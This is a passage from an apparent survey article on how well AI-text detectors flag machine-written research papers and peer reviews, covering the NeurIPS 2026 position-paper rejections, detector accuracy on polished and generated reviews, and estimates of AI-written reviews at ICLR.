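| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Gartenberg and colleagues think that editors mostly made these decisions without recognising the writing as AI-generated. If so, the scores carry information about the manuscripts, because random detector errors would not correlate with editors' judgements. The AACR's journals also rejected flagged manuscripts before review more often, wherever the authors worked.

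According to the online appendix to *More Versus Better*, a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with a 25-point higher chance of rejection without review. When the researchers compared different submissions by the same first author, the difference shrank to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the gap may therefore reflect which authors rely heavily on AI, so the table doesn't show that using a model made the papers worse.

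The appendix also has some of the missing evidence on non-native writers. Among 2,022 submissions from before ChatGPT, abstracts by teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries scored 0.003 lower than the others, a negligible difference. After ChatGPT's release, their average score rose 0.063 more than other teams' did. Pangram thus seems to have scored the two groups alike until one began using language models more. Since the comparison relies on where authors work, it could have missed a small bias against non-native writers.

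Screening also raises a confidentiality problem, because someone has to send unpublished work to an outside company. *Organization Science* and NeurIPS both had agreements under which Pangram kept none of their data. A reviewer who uploads a manuscript privately has no such agreement, and *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* says that its pledge does not excuse reviewers who break confidentiality this way.

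*Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) describes three papers that reputable journals sent out for review within two months. Munger judged them, from reading alone, to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and none of the authors had disclosed it fully. When Munger raised the concern, the editors replied that they would do nothing beyond letting Munger mention it in a critical review.

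### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, by contrast, the NeurIPS position-paper track enforced its rule that authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The chairs then ran about 970 submissions through Pangram 3.3.2, with its usual cut-off of 0.75 for each window.

For a baseline, they ran the same software on papers from other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency whose papers resemble position papers. The 2022 FAccT papers served as a control because they predate ChatGPT. The table shows how many papers had at least half, at least 90% or all of their windows flagged.

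| Papers | Number | 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022, accepted | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025, accepted | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| Position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

The jump from 2025 to 2026 is strong evidence of real AI use, because the chairs used the same detector for both years and ordinary human writing could hardly have changed so much in twelve months. None of the 159 control papers was flagged, so probably fewer than 2% of papers written without AI reach 50%.

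Pangram may flag a long window when a model wrote only part of it, so the chairs also tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. They checked how this changed the results for ten position papers that ChatGPT had written.

| Window length | Average score of the ten generated papers | Generated papers scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 250 to 350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 |
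| About 50 words | 62% | 0 of 10 |

They chose 100 words as a compromise. The share of submissions scoring 90% or more then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, while the share scoring 50% or more fell only from 70.5% to 62.3%.

If every submission above 90% on the default windows had been fully generated, about seven in ten of them should have stayed above 90% on the shorter windows. That would be roughly 30% of all submissions, but only 12.7% stayed above 90%. Many of the submissions that fell below 90% were probably mixtures of human and machine writing, or human drafts that a model had rewritten. This estimate is based on only ten generated papers, but the gap is large.

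The chairs also tested which kinds of AI help lead to a flag. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers from 2022 and had GPT-5.5 change it in ways ranging from proofreading to writing a new passage on the topic. Pangram flagged none of the passages after edits that the rule permits, but flagged the clearly forbidden uses. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if GPT-5.5 had written 20% or less of the text.

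On this evidence, the chairs adopted the following thresholds.

| Outcome | Share of windows flagged | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejected | 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one above this threshold | 79 |
| Rejected | 50% or more | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or made no declaration | 22 |
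| Asked for evidence | 80% to 90% | None | 123 |

The scores must come from the 100-word windows, since the default windows would have put over 400 papers in the first row. The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked for evidence on another 123 (12.7%). The thresholds were cautious in that the chairs took no action on about 300 other papers in which Pangram had flagged at least half of the windows.

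### Calibration and appeals

The chairs' case is weakest on calibration for copy-edited papers. The FAccT 2022 papers show how Pangram scores text that people wrote without a chatbot, but the rule allowed authors to have a model copy-edit their text. The relevant false positive rate is therefore the share of copy-edited papers that score 80% or more. The chairs had no collection of such papers, only ten passages of 100 words. Even if Pangram flagged a quarter of all copy-edited passages, it would flag none in a sample of ten about 6% of the time.

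A quarter of the windows is still far below 80%, so the thresholds leave a wide margin if errors are spread evenly. The earlier window calculation showed that the margin is much smaller if Pangram's errors cluster in the work of particular authors, and such clustering can't be detected from ten passages from ten different papers. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram 3.2 flagged most abstracts after a model had rewritten them to sound better, although they used a lower threshold and a prompt that allowed more than copy-editing. An author who gave a similar instruction for every paragraph could therefore get a very high score, even if all the arguments were the author's own.

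NeurIPS would probably reply that such an author had broken the rule anyway. The chairs list large changes to wording and sentence structure as borderline, even when the claims stay the same. They accept that careful authors who use AI heavily often can't be told apart from careless ones, and think the research community shouldn't have to bear the burden of making finer distinctions. A reader of obviously machine-written prose can't know whether the authors checked every line. In the chairs' view, authors who work this way should keep records and be ready to show them.

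That argument is stronger for the 123 authors or teams who could submit evidence than for the 178 papers rejected outright. The second row of the table is the most questionable. The chairs normally asked for evidence when the detector flagged 85% of a paper's windows, but they rejected the paper without appeal if one of its authors had another rejected paper. A second flag adds little evidence if the author's natural style triggers the detector, and the author then loses the chance to explain either paper. Co-authors who had nothing to do with the other paper also lose the chance to explain.

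The rule in the third row penalises an inconsistent or missing declaration. This makes sense when the detector is right, because authors who deny using AI in a half machine-written paper have misled the conference, but when the detector is wrong, the rule punishes authors for telling the truth. The control suggests that this is rare. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 2% of unaided papers, the highest rate that the FAccT papers make plausible, about six in 300 would be wrongly rejected, and the true number is probably lower.

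Authors who could respond had until 15 June, about two weeks, to supply a version history with three marked stages: a draft from before any AI edits, the version just after the largest AI edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. The original policy had asked for a declaration but had not mentioned version histories, so some authors may not have kept any. The format is also harder to follow for people who wrote without AI, since they have no "before" and "after" to mark. The chairs said they might accept well-reasoned equivalents.

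Karr and colleagues recommend similar evidence for every case. They would use a detector's score, if at all, as one input alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation. This would have meant reviewing 301 sets of documents instead of 123, a lot of work for a small team of volunteers but possible.

In its June newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the numbers of rejections and requests but did not report how any appeals ended. The outcomes would help check the thresholds, because each convincing version history would identify a permitted paper that had scored between 80% and 90%. They would probably undercount such papers, since some honest authors would have lacked old drafts or withdrawn their papers instead of assembling the documents.

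## Accuracy on peer reviews

A peer review usually runs to a few hundred words, so it gives a detector much less text than a paper does. But the editor also has the manuscript, and can use a model to generate a review of it for comparison.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors with and without that extra information. Its dataset contains 788,984 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, half written by people and half by five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received the paper, the conference's reviewing guidelines and form, and a human reviewer's recommendation.

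Language models tend to write favourable reviews. When Demetrio and colleagues asked models for reviews without suggesting a verdict, only 35 of about 27,000 rated the paper below the acceptance threshold. Matching the recommendations of machine-written and human reviews therefore stops a detector from succeeding just by recognising praise.

### Open detectors on generated reviews

Yu and colleagues set the thresholds of 18 open detectors on one group of ICLR reviews, then tested them on other reviews. The human reviews all predated ChatGPT. At a target false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught 45% to 86% of the generated reviews, depending on which model wrote them. The other 17 detectors each caught less than 20%.

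They also tried a method called Anchor, which uses the manuscript:

1. A language model writes its own review of the paper, the "anchor".
2. Another network converts the anchor and the submitted review into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. The software measures how similar the two lists are, and flags the review if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The software can also produce anchors with several models and flag a review that matches any of them. The table shows the share of generated reviews that each method detected.

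| Reviews written by | Binoculars, target 0.1% | Anchor, target 0.1% | Binoculars, target 1% | Anchor, target 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 63.5% | 45.2% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.5% | 59.7% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 59.6% | 77.0% | 81.8% |

Anchor helped most with GPT-4o and made no real difference with Gemini. At the stricter setting, both methods missed over a third of each model's reviews. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.2% of the human reviews at that setting, twice the target, although the reviews used to set its threshold came from a very similar conference.

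Anchor works because models tend to make the same points about a paper. Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews closely and found that GPT-4o repeated generic criticisms that the human reviewers of the same papers hadn't made. The human reviewers often named earlier work that the authors had missed, but GPT-4o never did. Telling models to avoid these habits changed detection AUC by at most 0.01 across 6,000 new reviews.

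Binoculars did far better in the test by Demetrio and colleagues, flagging every review that GPT-4o models had written through a service called ChatPDF. They also ran it on about 35,000 human reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022, and it flagged six, or about one in 5,900, far fewer than the 1% they expected at their cut-off.

Binoculars detected all of these reviews but only 17% of GPT-4o's in the other study. The choice of threshold can't explain the difference, because the false positive rate was also lower here, so the texts must have differed. ChatPDF's reviews were long, often around 800 words including the summary, and all came from three nearly identical prompts. ChatPDF may also have added its own instructions or settings.

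Binoculars flagged less than 1% of later human-submitted reviews in each year, 217 from ICLR 2024 and 327 from ICLR 2025. Nobody knows whether people or models wrote them. The true number of generated reviews was probably higher, since Binoculars misses many reviews written by other models.

### Five levels of assistance

Saha and colleagues used newer models, included commercial detectors, and varied how much a person contributed to each review. Their 50,156 reviews consist of 3,499 by people, 44,657 that a model wrote or polished, and 2,000 that a rewriting tool had disguised. Such tools made all five detectors they tested worse at recognising machine-written reviews.

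The reviews fall into an easy and a hard set. In the easy set, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 wrote the reviews with one prompt for each level of assistance. In the hard set, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three open models wrote them with at least four prompts per level. The next table shows the share of hard-set reviews that each detector labelled "AI", along with the results for unaided reviews.

| How the review came about | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood | Binoculars |
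|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model had the paper and reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% | 46.0% | 21.6% |
| Model also had published advice on reviewing | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 22.3% |
| Model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
| Model polished a person's review | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Unaided | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

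Across the first two rows combined, Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%. The three open detectors did much worse, partly because Saha and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged none of the human reviews in a separate sample. The newer models and more varied prompts also made detection much harder. In the easy set, Fast-DetectGPT had caught every fully generated review and Binoculars about half.

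Pangram was about 32 times as likely to label a fully generated review "AI" as a polished one, so a flag is strong evidence that a review was generated rather than polished. But if polished reviews greatly outnumber generated ones, about half of the flags could still be wrong, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a polishing-only policy. Their conclusion is convincing for a conference that punishes reviewers on the label alone, but a conference that uses the label only to decide whom to question needs less accuracy.

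The risk for an honest reviewer also depends on which model does the polishing.

| Model that polished the review | Labelled "AI" by Pangram | Labelled "AI" by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Pangram was 11 times as likely to label a review "AI" if the reviewer had polished it with Qwen rather than GPT-5, although both uses followed the same rule. The 3.1% average therefore applies only to this mix of models. The rate could be much higher or lower at a conference whose reviewers mostly use one chatbot.

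The human reviews came from PeerRead, a public collection that Pangram and GPTZero may have used for training. Saha and colleagues warn that the detectors may therefore do worse on new reviews. They argue that this doesn't weaken their main conclusion, because the detectors mislabelled polished reviews even with that possible advantage. The problem is harder to dismiss for unaided reviews, where they rely on Pangram's own claim that it wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000.

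### Is a review from key points a violation?

At the third level of assistance, a person supplied the main points and a model with access to the paper expanded them into a review. Saha and colleagues concede that "mixed" describes these reviews best, but count them as violations of a polishing-only policy because the model did more than polish. Pangram labelled 92.6% of them "AI" and only 5.8% "Mixed". If a conference allowed this kind of help, Pangram would wrongly flag nearly all reviews written this way.

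Yu and colleagues tested a similar case, in which GPT-4.1 reduced human reviews to bullet points and then wrote full reviews from the bullet points alone. They took a more lenient view of this use, suggesting it could be legitimate because the ideas still come from a person. Anchor flagged 18.6% of these reviews at the 1% setting and 5.8% at the 0.1% setting.

The two results are compatible. GPT-4.1 didn't have the papers, so it had little basis for adding its own points. In addition, Anchor compares meaning, whereas Pangram's score depends heavily on wording, and a model wrote almost all of the wording in both experiments.

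### Giving the detector the manuscript

Any prompt used to generate a review probably included the paper, so Saha and colleagues gave the scoring model the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion before the review.

Fast-DetectGPT then caught 3 to 6 percentage points more of the reviews at each of the first three levels, but it also flagged 9.5% of polished reviews, up from 4.6%, and 0.9% of unaided ones, up from 0.2%. Log-likelihood caught 10 to 14 points more, but flagged 4.2% of polished reviews, up from zero. Binoculars' results hardly changed. The false flags probably increased because polished reviews also discuss the paper, so the manuscript makes their wording more predictable too.

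They also tested a more elaborate version of Anchor's approach, in which a classifier judged each submitted review by its similarity to 45 generated reviews of the same paper. The best version caught over 98% of fully generated reviews but wrongly flagged 4% of polished reviews and 2% of unaided ones. Pangram made fewer errors of both kinds without seeing the paper.

Finally, they trained a RoBERTa classifier on peer reviews. When its training data included reviews from the models being tested, it caught nearly all the generated reviews and flagged only 1.4% of polished ones, which was better than Pangram. When they left Qwen's reviews out of the training data, it flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen had polished, and when they left out Llama 3.1's, it caught only 87.5% of the reviews Llama wrote from the more elaborate prompts. A conference that trained its own detector would have the same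 trouble with new models as the developers of general classifiers.

### Looking at the claims in a review

To find out where a reviewer's judgements came from, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, combine wording with the individual claims that a review makes. Their detector works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the review into claims and keeps those that express a judgement, a suggestion or a question. It drops plain summaries of the paper.
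2. The software does the same for three AI-generated reviews of the paper that give it the same score.
3. For each claim in the submitted review, it finds the most similar claim in the generated reviews.
4. A classifier combines five measures based on the claims with four based on wording, such as perplexity and the Fast-DetectGPT score.

The most useful measure is the average similarity of the best matches:

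average match = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ

where n is the number of claims in the submitted review and sᵢ is the similarity between claim i and its closest match. If a review makes three claims with best matches of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its average is 0.70. The median was about 0.73 for generated reviews and 0.64 for both human and polished ones. Polishing therefore left this measure almost unchanged, as it should if the model kept the reviewer's points.

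On reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, Sem-Detect identified 91% of generated reviews. It labelled fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews and 0.7% of unaided ones as AI-generated. Pangram's rate for polished reviews was about the same in the experiment by Saha and colleagues, although the two tests used different reviews and models.

Duarte and colleagues also report that Sem-Detect caught 76% of generated reviews at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 61% for EditLens. The test had only about 600 human reviews, so a rate of 0.1% means less than one wrongly flagged review, and the estimates have uncertainties of 11 and 16 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 1%, Sem-Detect caught 97% and EditLens 96%.

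Sem-Detect would be a poor choice for a no-LLM policy, because it labelled 35% of unaided reviews as polished. The share of generated reviews it caught also fell from 91% to 67% with unfamiliar models, and to 65% when the prompts were unfamiliar too. It labelled most of the missed reviews as polished, which protects honest reviewers but lets many violations through.

Sem-Detect and EditLens gave very different results for reviews of about 600 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. EditLens classed 24% as AI-generated, 32% as AI-polished and 44% as human. Sem-Detect's figures were 5%, 61% and 34%. Nobody knows the true shares, but Sem-Detect's test errors suggest that its figure for human reviews is too low. If it again misclassified 35% of unaided human reviews as polished, about half of the reviews were unaided. Its 5% figure may also be too low, because it misses many reviews generated by models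 it wasn't built for.

### Ideas from one source, words from another

In *PeerPrism* (April 2026), Sadeghian, Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues present a collection of 20,690 reviews that separates the origin of the ideas from the origin of the text. They started with 674 human reviews of 160 papers and used six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to produce the rest. Two of the seven detectors they tested show the difference between idea origin and text origin most clearly.

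| Type of review | Ideas | Wording | Flagged by Anchor | Flagged by Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human | 0.9% | 9.5% |
| Fully generated | AI | AI | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| Human review, rewritten | Human | AI | 1.2% | 62.8% |
| New review from a human review's main ideas | Human | AI | 3.7% | 90.7% |
| Human review, expanded using the paper | Mixed | AI | 18.1% | 74.0% |
| Human review merged with four AI reviews | Mixed | AI | 41.2% | 81.3% |

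The two detectors are almost equally accurate, at 90.4% and 89.5%, on the usual test of telling human reviews from fully generated ones. But their results differ sharply when a model has reworded a person's ideas, since Anchor responds mainly to the ideas and Fast-DetectGPT mainly to the wording. Anchor therefore fits a policy that allows LLMs only for polishing much better. Fast-DetectGPT would be more useful for enforcing a ban on LLMs if it didn't flag so many human reviews.

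In the paper's text, Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 25.8% of rewritten reviews, but the chart gives that figure for DetectGPT and 62.8% for Fast-DetectGPT. The human reviews date from 2021 to 2024, so some of the later ones may contain AI text, and a few of the apparent false positives may be correct detections.

The style of the reviews helps explain these results. Human reviews used first-person words such as "I" and "we" about five times each, rewritten ones about twice and fully generated ones less than once. Rewriting hardly changed how often a review cited other work or referred to particular sections of the paper, which suggests that the model kept much of the substance while replacing the reviewer's voice.

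The collection has no reviews in which a person puts a model's ideas into their own words. *IdeaLens* (2026), which sorts test collections by the origin of the ideas and the text, lists no such reviews in the collections by Yu, Saha or Duarte and their colleagues either. Anchor compares meaning, so it might detect some such reviews, but these tests don't show how many.

A review can be labelled correctly as a whole and still combine ideas from a person and a model. For example, a reviewer may have found three weaknesses and taken a fourth from a chatbot. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore attributes each insight separately to a person, a model or both.

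### A harder test in more fields

In *PeerReveal*, Li, Duarte and Li (November 2026) tested detectors on 5,430 reviews. A third were written by people, a third by models, and a third by models rewriting a person's judgements. To make the test difficult, the researchers searched automatically for instructions that made models write good reviews and fool existing detectors. The rewriting models saw only notes taken from the human reviews, so their texts were closer to expanded key points than to polished drafts.

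Only the fully generated reviews counted as violations. At a false positive rate of 1%, Sem-Detect caught 27% of them, Anchor 26% and EditLens 0.1%. EditLens probably did so badly because it measures how much a model has shaped the wording, and a model had also worded the rewritten reviews, which were permitted.

Their own detector, also called PeerReveal, caught 61%. It compares claims much as Sem-Detect does, but learns from the individual claims rather than from a few averages. At its normal setting, it labelled 91.4% of generated reviews, 8.4% of rewritten ones and 1.7% of human ones as AI. The test favoured it because its developers had chosen between versions of it using reviews made with the same kinds of instructions. On the reviews by Saha and colleagues, its F1 score for separating the three types was 0.68, slightly higher than EditLens's 0.64.

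Most other evidence about peer reviews comes from machine-learning conferences, but a third of the reviews in this test came from *Nature Communications* and another third from psychology and social science papers in *PeerJ*. At a false positive rate of 1%, PeerReveal caught 78% of the generated machine-learning reviews but only about 50% in each of the other two groups. Results from ICLR therefore may not apply to psychology journals.

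### Why results on polished text disagree

In published studies, detectors flagged between 0% and about 80% of polished text. The table lists some of these rates and the kind of help each study tested.

| Study | Help from the model | Detector and meaning of a flag | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Copy-edited ten 100-word passages | Pangram 3.3.2, above 0.75 | 0% |
| Saha and colleagues | Corrected 100 reviews with Grammarly | Pangram 3.0, "AI" | 0% |
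| Saha and colleagues | Polished reviews without changing the content | Pangram 3.0, "AI" | 3.1% |
| Saha and colleagues | Same reviews | Pangram 3.0, "AI" or "Mixed" | 25.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Lightest of four levels of editing | Binoculars, 1% target | 2.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Heaviest level of editing | Binoculars, 1% target | 26.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | Same heavily edited reviews | Anchor, 1% target | 82.3% |
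| Karr and colleagues | Rewrote recent abstracts to "sound better" | Pangram 3.2, 0.5 or more | 80.1% |

Ten passages are too few to distinguish a rate of 0% from one of 3.1%, so some of the disagreement is only apparent. The result for Grammarly is stronger evidence of a lower rate, because a detector with a 3.1% rate would flag none of 100 reviews only about 4% of the time. A true rate of 2% is still plausible, though. Pangram also labelled 11 of those 100 reviews "Mixed", which could matter under a strict no-LLM policy.

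The polishing instructions explain much of the remaining difference. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the technical content, did not give them the paper and discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original. With looser prompts, the models often added content, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the reviews "AI". In one example, a reviewer had asked how the authors trained part of their system. The polished version also asked for clearer notation and more ablation studies (tests that remove one part of a system at a time). A reviewer may therefore believe that a chatbot only improved the English when it also added criticisms.

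Anchor flagged 82.3% of the most heavily edited reviews in one study but only 1.2% of the rewritten ones in PeerPrism, with a false positive rate of about 1% on human reviews in both. The amount of new content may also explain this difference, since Anchor is designed to detect changes in meaning and the instructions for PeerPrism's rewrites didn't allow new information.

Other kinds of permitted help gave rates closer to 3%. When Saha and colleagues asked models to polish reviews using British English, short sentences and no dashes or semicolons, Pangram labelled 2.4% of the results "AI". The researchers also translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back, using a different translation program in each direction. Pangram labelled at least about 1% of these reviews "AI" for every combination, and 4.5% for one. This test only roughly approximates a reviewer who writes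 in Chinese and translates once, because the text was translated twice.

The choice of model may have made the NeurIPS test look especially reassuring. The chairs edited their passages with GPT-5.5, and reviews polished by its predecessor, GPT-5, had the lowest rate with Pangram, at 0.5%. Karr and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, and an older Gemini model had one of the highest rates. The models have changed since, so this can only be part of the explanation.

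Length may matter too, since the NeurIPS passages had only 100 words and the reviews about 350.

The effect of the detector's version is less clear. The three studies with Pangram used versions 3.0, 3.2 and 3.3.2, but each tested different texts, so any differences in their results could come from the update or the prompt. Detectors also differ in what they are trained to recognise. MELD, which was trained on AI rewrites of human passages, flagged 39.5% of polished reviews.

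The flag rate also depends on what counts as a flag. Counting Pangram's "Mixed" label multiplies its rate on the same polished reviews by about eight. A conference could measure its own rate by having several current models polish pre-ChatGPT reviews in ways its rules allow, then running the results through the exact detector version and threshold it plans to use.

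## Estimating and policing machine-written reviews at conferences

A conference can estimate what share of its review text is machine-written without deciding who wrote any particular review. Suppose the word "commendable" appears in 1% of the review sentences that people write and in 10% of those a chatbot writes. If it appears in 2% of all the sentences a conference receives, the machine-written share is (2 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 11%. The word is weak evidence about a single sentence, since only 56% of the sentences containing it would come from the chatbot. But chance variation averages out over a large collection, so the standard error of the estimated share is about 1.6 percentage points with 10,000 sentences and below 0.2 with a million.

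### A share estimated from adjectives

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this with many words at once. (Liang also led the 2023 study of TOEFL essays.) They treat a collection of reviews as a mixture of two sources:

(1 − α) × P + α × Q

where P gives the probability of each possible sentence if a person wrote it, Q gives the probability if a model wrote it, and α is the machine-written share. They then look for the α that makes the observed sentences most probable, which means maximising

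L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(xᵢ) + α × Q(xᵢ)]

over all sentences xᵢ. Nobody can know the probability of every possible sentence, so they reduced each one to the adjectives it contains:

P(x) = Π p(t) for adjectives in x × Π (1 − p(t)) for adjectives not in x

Here p(t) is the share of human sentences that contain adjective t, and Π multiplies the terms together. Q is calculated the same way from machine-written sentences. The human sentences came from about 40,000 ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. The researchers generated the machine sentences by giving a language model papers and the conference's reviewing instructions.

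The formula treats adjectives as independent of each other, which they aren't, so Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and machine reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% machine-written. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and NeurIPS reviews and less than 2.4 for CoRL, a robotics conference. The team then estimated the share of machine-written sentences in real reviews.

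| Conference | Last reviews before ChatGPT | First reviews after |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP (language processing) | no data | 16.9% |

The true share of machine-written text before ChatGPT was presumably close to zero, so one or two percentage points of each later estimate may be error. Reviews for 15 Nature Portfolio journals showed no significant rise in the estimated share.

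An estimate of 10.6% could mean that a model wrote about a tenth of the reviews in full, or about a tenth of the sentences in every review. Liang and colleagues doubt that many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews. The estimate barely rose when they used ChatGPT only to correct typos and grammar, but nearly all of the text counted as machine-written when ChatGPT expanded an outline of a person's points. Like a fluency score, the estimate therefore depends on who worded the reviews, regardless of whose opinions they contain.

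These figures describe reviewing in 2023, and the method becomes less accurate as chatbots' vocabulary changes. In the example, suppose a newer chatbot uses "commendable" in only 5% of its sentences and writes 20% of the text. The word would appear in 1.8% of sentences, and the method would estimate the machine-written share at 9% if it still used the old reference figures. Changes in human writing can cause errors too. Alpha, the method that Elazar and Antoniak had to correct for false positives, works the same way.

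### The count at ICLR 2026

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a chatbot had written some reviews of a paper he had submitted to ICLR, and in November 2025 he offered a reward for an analysis of the conference's reviews. Pangram took up the offer and ran EditLens on all of them, roughly 75,800 in total. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that EditLens labelled 15,899 reviews (21%) fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. Pangram classified each review separately and added up the results instead of using a mixture model, so any classification errors carried over into the total.

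As a check, Pangram ran the same software on more than 10,000 ICLR reviews from 2022. It labelled none fully generated and 12 AI-edited, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). The highest error rate compatible with finding no fully generated reviews is about 0.03%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly label only 23 of 75,800 reviews written without AI, so such mistakes can't explain much of the 15,899 it labelled fully generated.

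But the check included no polished reviews, so it doesn't answer the objection by Saha and colleagues that the 21% probably includes partly human reviews. Even if reviewers had polished half of all the ICLR reviews, the 3.1% error rate for polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' tests would account for only about 1,200 of the "AI" labels and leave the share above 19%. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes matter more, because Pangram labelled nearly all of those "AI". If a third of the 15,899 reviews labelled "AI" began as the reviewer's own notes, the fully generated share would drop to 14%. Nobody knows the real fraction, and estimates can differ widely, as Sem-Detect found 5% in a sample of the same conference's reviews.

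Emi argues that many reviewers let models judge the papers for them, because reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores. If models had only reworded the reviewers' opinions, the scores should have been the same. Plagiarism Today reports averages of 4.4 for fully generated reviews and 4.1 for human ones. This is weak evidence, since hurried reviewers may be both more generous and more likely to use a chatbot. The gap is also small. Models were so lenient in the tests by Demetrio and colleagues that reviewers who let a model decide the score would probably have produced a larger gap.

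ICLR's rules allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, so a detector's flag didn't prove a violation. In its first response, ICLR said it would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, would then identify the poor reviews. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

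In a later retrospective, ICLR (2026) said it had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs only about reviews that both had labelled entirely generated. It asked area chairs to treat the label as one aspect of a review's quality, as they would if a review were extremely short. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool. This approach protects people who had a model polish a thoughtful review, but it also lets a reviewer submit a generated review without consequences if the area chair finds it good enough. The retrospective doesn't give the number of reviews that both detectors flagged.

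### When two detectors disagree

Requiring two detectors to agree prevents false accusations only if they tend to make different mistakes, and it can miss a lot of machine text. Gusev (2026) ran MELD and GigaCheck on conference and journal reviews in *Twice-Told Critiques*, a study whose code and text were written by AI models. Gusev set both thresholds on the same 110,080 reviews from before 2023, so that each detector flagged about 0.1% of them. The detectors' results diverged on ICLR's later reviews.

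| ICLR reviews | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |

An organiser using MELD would conclude that AI use more than tripled from 2025 to 2027, while one using GigaCheck would see almost no change.

Across 415,248 reviews from 2023 onwards, from conferences and journals, both detectors flagged 12.2%, only MELD flagged 24.9%, only GigaCheck flagged 2.1%, and neither flagged the remaining 60.8%. They therefore gave the same verdict on 73% of reviews, but much of this agreement would have happened by chance. MELD flagged 37.1% of reviews in total and GigaCheck 14.3%. If their verdicts had been unrelated, they would have agreed on

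0.371 × 0.143 + 0.629 × 0.857 = 0.59

or 59% of reviews. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the detectors achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.73 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value comes mostly from the difference in how many reviews the two detectors flag. MELD flagged 85% of the reviews that GigaCheck flagged, but it flagged about 2.6 times as many overall. With such different totals, kappa couldn't have exceeded 0.44.

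Gusev's tests on texts of known origin explain part of the difference. Both detectors rarely flag unaided writing, but MELD flags more polished and generated reviews than GigaCheck does. MELD flagged 39.5% of human reviews that GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, had polished, while GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. On 5,000 reviews that five older models had written from the papers alone, MELD flagged all of them and GigaCheck flagged 65.6%.

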